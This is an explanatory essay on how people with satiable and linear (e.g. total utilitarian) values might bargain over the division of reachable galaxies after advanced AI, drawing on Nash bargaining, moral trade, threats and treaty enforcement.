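Forethought offers a rough guess about how large a part altruists would be of all the people with linear preferences by the time people divide up space. If one person in N is an altruist, altruists would make up about 10 in N of those with approximately linear preferences. For example, if 1% of people were altruists, they would be about 10% of linear people. If all the altruists were linear, this would mean that about one person in ten was linear, whether for good, bad or selfish reasons. (The guess can't apply if more than a tenth of people are altruists, since they would then outnumber the group they belong to.)

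More than one in ten participants in the lottery study chose the top prize, but even one person in ten could direct most of the resources in space if everyone else had little use for them.

The share could grow in two ways. As people got richer, they would act on weak linear wishes they couldn't afford to act on before, as Anna and Ben do. Reflection might persuade people that happiness matters just as much when it is far away or when there is already a lot of it. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make far more reflection possible. It also warns that more reflection could move people's views further apart, just as two people who walk from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

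Many people may not want to follow their reflection to its conclusion. For example, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after thousands of years of thought, they would no longer see any reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

Someone who reflects but remains unsure could still act like a total utilitarian. Suppose a person is 99% confident in a bounded view and 1% confident in the linear one, and assumes that both give common-sense utopia a value of 1. The linear view then gives the best possible future a value of 10²². Weighted by the person's confidence in each view, that future is worth about 10²⁰, so the linear view determines almost all of their choices. If the person instead assumes that the two views agree on the value of the best possible future, the bounded view has most of the influence. Forethought thinks that the more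 plausible ways of comparing the views give linear ones more influence, but draws no firm conclusion. A weakness of those methods is that any theory could determine a person's decisions if the stakes were high enough according to that theory.

### Whether a utilitarian future would be a human one

Suppose total utilitarians end up with nearly all the reachable galaxies. One could say that human values have kept their share, because humans developed this moral view from the ordinary thought that if one happy life is good, another is good too. The well-being these utilitarians create could also include friendship, art and love, as Bostrom allowed. Most people would recognise a galaxy full of such lives as something humans had wanted.

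But total utilitarians might not create lives like these. Forethought gives an argument that begins with a world of many very different people, all of them happy. If everyone's well-being rises to the level of the happiest person's, the world gets better. It then has the same amounts of well-being as a world of copies of the happiest person. If only amounts of well-being matter, the world of copies is therefore also better than the original, varied one. On this view, the best use of fixed resources is to find the life that produces the most well-being per unit of resources and repeat it everywhere. If pleasure is all that matters, that life might be a brief and simple experience of bliss, with no friendship or art.

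The second answer is that human-like values would have lost almost everything, since most people care about much more than the amount of pleasure in the universe. This answer is better if the utilitarians do fill space with copies. Human origin is a poor test of whether a value is human-like, because a person could also decide to make as many paperclips as possible, and that would still produce a universe of paperclips.

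Even so, people who wanted only common-sense utopia might lose very little by their own standard if the utilitarians left them one solar system. A strict total utilitarian would have a reason not to, because by Bostrom's figures the star that supports their hundred billion people could instead run a hundred trillion times as many simulated minds.

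## Dividing the galaxies between satiable and linear values

Total utilitarians might leave some stars to other people in exchange for a larger share, even if they could make better use of every star. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

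This would be a moral trade, which Ord (2015) defines in *Moral Trade* as a trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Neither would have done their part alone, but each thinks the good the deal does far outweighs their own small sacrifice.

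The bargain over galaxies involves even less sacrifice than the one in which Paul gives up meat, which he may miss. The two values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same stock of resources can almost fully satisfy both, so people who need only one galaxy would hardly miss the others.

### Nardo's four premises

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar division into layers around Earth. The innermost layer resembles the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. People further out live for centuries or have mechanical bodies, and the outermost layers serve values that scale with resources, perhaps in forms that nobody today would recognise. Nardo likes this future but gives it only about a 5% chance, based on multiplying the probabilities of four premises.

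| Premise | What it claims | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Value composition | Both kinds of value have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the figures is correct only if the premises are independent or each figure already assumes that the premises above it are true. If the division were certain to last, the total would rise to about 17%.

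Nardo expects markets, negotiation and even war to produce an efficient allocation, because each side would fight hardest or pay most for what it valued most. A commenter on the essay expects a real war to end with one side taking everything. Negotiation is easier to analyse because economists have a standard way to predict its result.

### How bargaining could set the shares

Suppose a satiable side and a linear side have to agree on how to divide the reachable galaxies. If the satiable side gets a share x, its value is 1 − exp(−x/k), with k = 0.002, and the linear side's value is 1 − x. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

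In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains, where a gain is the improvement over having no agreement. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- It never leaves an improvement for both sides unused.
- It treats the two sides alike if their positions are identical.
- It gives the same answer whatever scale represents each side's value.
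- Its answer stays the same if options that it did not choose disappear.

The condition about scales matters because there is no obvious way to compare a unit of the satiable side's value with a unit of the linear side's.

The product to maximise is

(1 − exp(−x/k))(1 − x)

At its largest, giving the satiable side slightly more raises that side's value by the same percentage as it lowers the linear side's:

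(1/k)/(exp(x/k) − 1) = 1/(1 − x)

Solving for the x in the exponential gives

x = k ln(1 + (1 − x)/k)

The x remaining on the right makes little difference. Setting it to zero gives x = 0.002 × ln 501, or 0.01243, and putting that number back in on the right gives 0.01241. The satiable side therefore gets about 1.24% of the galaxies.

| Satiable side's share | Satiable side's value | Linear side's value | Product |
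|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39.3% | 99.9% | 0.393 |
| 0.5% | 91.8% | 99.5% | 0.913 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 99% | 0.983 |
| 1.24% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 0.986 |
| 2% | over 99.99% | 98% | 0.980 |
| 50% | practically 100% | 50% | 0.500 |

Another well-known rule, from the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. In this example, the satiable side would get 0.93% of the galaxies, and each side would get 99.1% of its maximum gain.

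Of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, 1.24% is about 250 million. A society that wanted only the Milky Way would ask for far fewer. If one galaxy gave it 99.3% of what it wanted, it would get about five under Nash's rule, and the linear side would lose about one four-billionth of the total.

### When the alternative is a fight

If rivals fail to agree, the result may be a winner-take-all fight rather than nothing for either side. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. If they are equally strong, fighting would get each side half of what it wants on average. The welfarists might instead agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on.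 Each side might then get about 60% of what it wants for certain.

A side's chance of winning a fight determines the least it will accept. The table shows how Nash's rule divides the galaxies between the satiable and linear sides, assuming that the winner of a fight would take them all and that fighting wastes no resources.

| Satiable side's chance of winning | Its share in the bargain | Its value | Linear side's value |
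|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.24% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 0.79% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 77.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 21.0% | 99.95% |

Even a side with a 1% chance of winning gets more than three quarters of what it wants. The arrangement works because the satiable side dislikes risk and the linear side doesn't mind it. Tomasik compares it to insurance, which benefits both parties although only the customer is averse to risk. But a very weak side still does badly, as in the last row. Tomasik accepts that such compromises give more to the powerful, and sees no way to avoid this.

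This gives a side that expects to lose ground a reason to bargain early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the United States and China before either has a decisive lead in AI. Suppose the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser one, and each country's value is the logarithm of what it controls. At even odds, each country would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an equal division, which guarantees each 5,000. Once one country is 95% sure of winning, it will refuse anything below about 6,300 units, including an equal division.

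### When each side already owns half

Now suppose each side will get half the galaxies if they don't reach an agreement. Half is enough to give the satiable side all it could want, to within one part in 10¹⁰⁸. It could almost double the linear side's value by giving up nearly all its galaxies, but it has no use for more galaxies, so the linear side would have to offer something else in return.

The value of resources to each side might depend on where they are. In an example from *Stratified Utopia*, one side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the other side has the opposite preference. If each starts with half of both, each has a value of 50.5. If they trade so that the first side has everything nearby and the second has everything distant, each has a value of 100.

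The satiable side might also want security. Suppose it has a 95% chance of keeping its home safe on its own, and the linear side could raise this to 99% without losing anything itself. Under Nash's rule, the satiable side would keep 1.74% of all galaxies and trade the rest of its half for this protection. Its expected value would rise from 95% to 99%, and the linear side's from 50% to 98.3%. Since the linear side gains so much, the satiable side could press for other terms, such as a promise that nobody will torture minds in any galaxy.

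An impatient satiable side could trade away later use of its resources to get more now. If it discounts the future at 0.1% a year, the time after the first 10,000 years accounts for only about 0.005% of the value of a permanent supply. It could keep its galaxies for those 10,000 years and then hand them over. Nardo objects to dividing time this way, because someone would eventually turn up to convert people's descendants and sacred sites into something else. A people who wanted their village to last forever would refuse such a deal.

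The satiable side also has good reasons not to sell. It might have misjudged its own wants. If k turned out to be 0.2 instead of 0.002, a share of 1.74% would give it only 8% of what it wanted, while half the galaxies would give it 92%. It should refuse the security deal if it thinks the chance of this mistake is more than about 5%. Selling could also make it less safe by strengthening the linear side, and the promised protection would have to outweigh that added danger.

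If the satiable side had a hard stop and felt completely safe, it would be like the owner with 20 units of surplus capital. Slight goodwill towards the linear side would be enough reason to give that side the spare galaxies, but slight goodwill towards anyone else might lead the satiable side to use them for those people instead.

Ownership could also bring out wishes that had not mattered before. Forethought points out that people with quasilinear preferences might accept a bargain today that satisfies their personal wants and gives them little else. Once they were very rich, they would want more resources for their linear wishes, as Anna and Ben did. If everyone first received an equal share of the galaxies, many people who now seem satiable might no longer want to sell their share.

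### Two linear sides

Two linear sides with different aims can gain much less from a deal. Suppose two equally strong sides want paperclips and staples. Dividing the galaxies equally gives each side 50% of its best outcome, and a fight that destroys nothing gives each the same on average. An agreement that gives one side more than this must give the other less. Both sides can still gain by avoiding the damage of a war. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the galaxies, each side could expect only 40% of its best outcome from a war.

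Groups with different values could gain more from dividing the galaxies if they needed different materials. Tomasik suggests that paperclip makers might want planets with iron and carbon, while people who wanted to run happy simulations might want stars for energy. The groups could also look for a hybrid good, which serves both aims at once. Forethought's example is a society of blissful and wise beings, which might please both people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom.

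If a hybrid good achieves a fraction h of what each side could achieve by using the same resources only for its own aim, filling every galaxy with it gives each side a fraction h of what it could achieve with all the galaxies. This is better than an equal division only if h is more than a half. A staple with a paperclip inside it might meet this condition. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best use of resources to be very specific for each linear value, in which case a hybrid would probably achieve little of either.

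Similar values can be especially hard to combine. Two people who both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, compete for the same resources and can't accept worship of the other's god as a substitute. Either might find it easier to trade with an environmentalist.

An agent with increasing returns would reject even an equal division. Tomasik imagines one that thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give it a quarter of the maximum value, but a coin toss for all the matter would give it half the maximum on average, so it would prefer the coin toss.

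### Threats

A party can also demand resources by threatening to do something the other side hates. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he agrees, she uses the galaxies for something he thinks worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show she means it. Forethought notes that in either case, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

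Threats could ruin a future in which nearly everything else went well. Suppose people use 99% of resources for happy lives and 1% to carry out threats. If the resulting misery counts 100 times as heavily as the happiness the same resources could produce, it slightly outweighs all the happiness.

A linear altruist, such as a utilitarian, is more vulnerable to blackmail than a group with satiable values that cares only about its own home. An enemy can hurt that group only by reaching its home, which the group may be able to defend. But a utilitarian cares about suffering everywhere, so an enemy can threaten to cause it in any galaxy. People with scruples may also refuse to make threats of their own. They could lose most of their resources to blackmail even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

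The researcher Tobias Baumann proposes a defence against threats, which is to adopt an extra goal that deliberately attracts them. For example, an AI system could learn to mind the creation of some harmless object as much as it minds suffering, so that blackmailers would threaten to make the object instead of causing suffering. This works only if blackmailers believe that the AI really minds. A legal system could ban threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every side would accept it or that it would necessarily last.

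### Keeping the agreement

After the bargain in the worked example, the linear side owns about 80 times as many galaxies as the satiable side. It could then take the remaining 1.24%, and the satiable side might be too weak to stop it.

Trust is a problem even in ordinary moral trades. Ord distinguishes trusting someone to keep a promise from trusting that they wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade. Victoria can ask Paul whether he still avoids meat, but neither can be sure he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. People might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop. Similarly, a satiable side could pretend to want distant galaxies so that the linear side would offer it something to give them up.

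Distance makes it much harder to check compliance. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light-years across. Even if delegates travelled as signals at the speed of light, those from the edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. A galaxy's inhabitants could destroy any inspectors and lie about it. He suggests that each galaxy could contain members of every faction to watch one another, but one faction might still wipe out the rest before help arrived.

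He thinks agreement would be easiest before anyone launches the first probes. The sides could divide up regions of space or send the same mixture of values everywhere. With a shared mixture, nobody would gain by settling more than their share of galaxies.

Rivals on Earth could begin by growing at the same pace. Forethought suggests that each could watch the other and retaliate against small violations, as long as neither could win with one surprise move. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited each side's defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. But the satiable side would lose this protection if it sold nearly all its galaxies.

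AI systems might then have to enforce the agreement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how two countries could do this:

1. They train an AI system to understand a treaty and enforce it.
2. They build obedience to the treaty into every military and police machine on both sides.
3. They store copies of the original system in many places.
4. They regularly use an original copy to check that the working systems still have the same goals.

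Both sides would have to understand AI systems well enough to verify what these machines would do, and each would have to be prevented from secretly building other machines. MacAskill claims only that such treaties would be possible in principle. They would be much harder to verify across millions of galaxies than between two countries, so a group with satiable values might want the treaty's machines at least in every star system from which an attack could reach them.

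A satiable side wouldn't need the linear side to keep its word if it could easily defend its home. MacAskill considers it plausible that settled star systems will be much easier to defend than to conquer. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also claims that a richer party need not threaten a poorer one's security, but defers the argument. If they are right, the original division could last indefinitely.

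Easy defence would make the original division even more important, because it would also protect anyone who had cheated or arrived first. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. There might be little time to choose a fairer method, since Forethought estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours could launch small probes to every star in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy.

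### When values change after the division

Even if both sides keep their promises for a million years, one might later want what the other has. The satiable side's descendants might decide that distant happy lives matter as much as their own, or the linear side might start to want Earth.

Advanced technology could let people fix their own values, or those of their children, to prevent such changes. This would protect the bargain, but it would also preserve any moral mistakes they made when they signed it. Forethought worries that future generations with carefully designed values might lose the ability to correct their predecessors' mistakes.

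The agreement could instead allow for revision. In a discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the parties could agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser future people to interpret them fairly. That would help if both sides had misunderstood their interests, but it would be risky for the satiable side if the linear side later had most of the influence over what counted as fair.

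Another commenter would rather have the United States and China build one superintelligent system that gave weight to both countries' values. A single system could make trades between those values, and there would be no separate camps to threaten each other or waste resources in a race. It would also present a united front to any aliens. But both countries would depend entirely on that system. A third commenter would prefer them to agree not to build a superintelligence until there is broad consensus that people know how to make it safe.

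### More bidders

So far there has been only one linear side. Suppose instead that n linear parties, each with its own aim, bargain with one satiable party, and that everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule now maximises the product of all their values, which gives

x = k ln(1 + (1 − x)/(nk))

| Linear parties | Satiable party's share | Satiable party's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24% | 99.8% |
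| 10 | 0.78% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 33.3% |

Each additional linear party has as much bargaining power as the satiable one, so the satiable party's share shrinks as more join. It would do better if all the linear parties negotiated as a single bloc, or if it could split into many parties that shared the same territory. One hundred such parties facing 100 linear ones would get the original 1.24% again. People who needed only one galaxy would have little to fear, since they would get between three and four galaxies even against 1,000 linear parties.

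Nardo expects AI systems with strange linear goals to drive up the price of stars in this way. But there is a limit to how much they could raise the price of the Milky Way. A linear party that only wants raw materials has no reason to pay more for the Milky Way than for another galaxy with the same materials, unless the Milky Way's position is useful. A satiable people with a claim to several distant galaxies could therefore probably afford to buy the Milky Way.

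That limit disappears if others want the place itself. Some Jews would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt on Jerusalem's Temple Mount, while many Muslims would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque there were destroyed to make room for it. Giving either group more distant galaxies would not settle the conflict. People who compete for status might also bid for land near Earth because it would be scarce and expensive.

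Alien civilisations could leave humanity fewer galaxies to divide. In the worked example, k corresponds to 40 million galaxies. If aliens left only 30 million, the satiable side would get 53% of what it wanted even if it took them all, so it would compete with the linear side for nearly every galaxy.

### Whether a 1% share is fair

*Stratified Utopia* defends a division of 99% to 1% by arguing that both sides would get about 99% of what they want, and nobody would have to mourn losing something they cared about. Nardo admits that taking almost all the stars doesn't feel nice, but doubts that counting stars measures fairness well, since the number of stars someone owns may be a poor indication of how much they value them.

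A common test of fairness is whether anyone would rather have another person's share. In the worked example, the satiable side would gain about 0.2 percentage points by swapping shares with the linear side, and the linear side would lose about 97.5, so the division nearly passes. An equal division would pass completely but leave the linear side with half of what it wants.

In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a problem for judging fairness by satisfaction. If one person is happy with beer and another needs champagne, making them equally satisfied requires giving the champagne drinker more money. Few people think an expensive taste alone gives someone a right to more money. The linear side has the most expensive taste possible, and the argument for giving it 99% of the galaxies is that nothing less would come close to satisfying it. If 99% of people are satiable and together get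 1.24% of the galaxies, each linear person would control about 7,900 times as many galaxies as each satiable person.

Dworkin's objection is weaker when extra resources are almost useless to everyone else. If the beer drinker has more money than they could ever spend, leaving the excess in their account helps nobody. But galaxies also bring power. A satiable side with 1% of the galaxies may get nearly everything it wants only as long as the other side lets it, so the division is much easier to defend if the satiable side can protect its share.

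Agreement between the two sides would not settle the matter either. Each side may have agreed only because it feared losing a fight. Ord also points out that a moral trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in it. Those people could include minds that the linear side later creates.

People born into the satiable side's share might also have a complaint. Nardo wants barriers that would stop those in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, because ordinary life might seem trivial beside what happens there. Someone could then die at 80 without knowing that people elsewhere live for centuries. Nardo proposes moving people to an outer layer when they die, if they would approve on reflection, but they would still have spent their first life under an agreement they knew nothing about.
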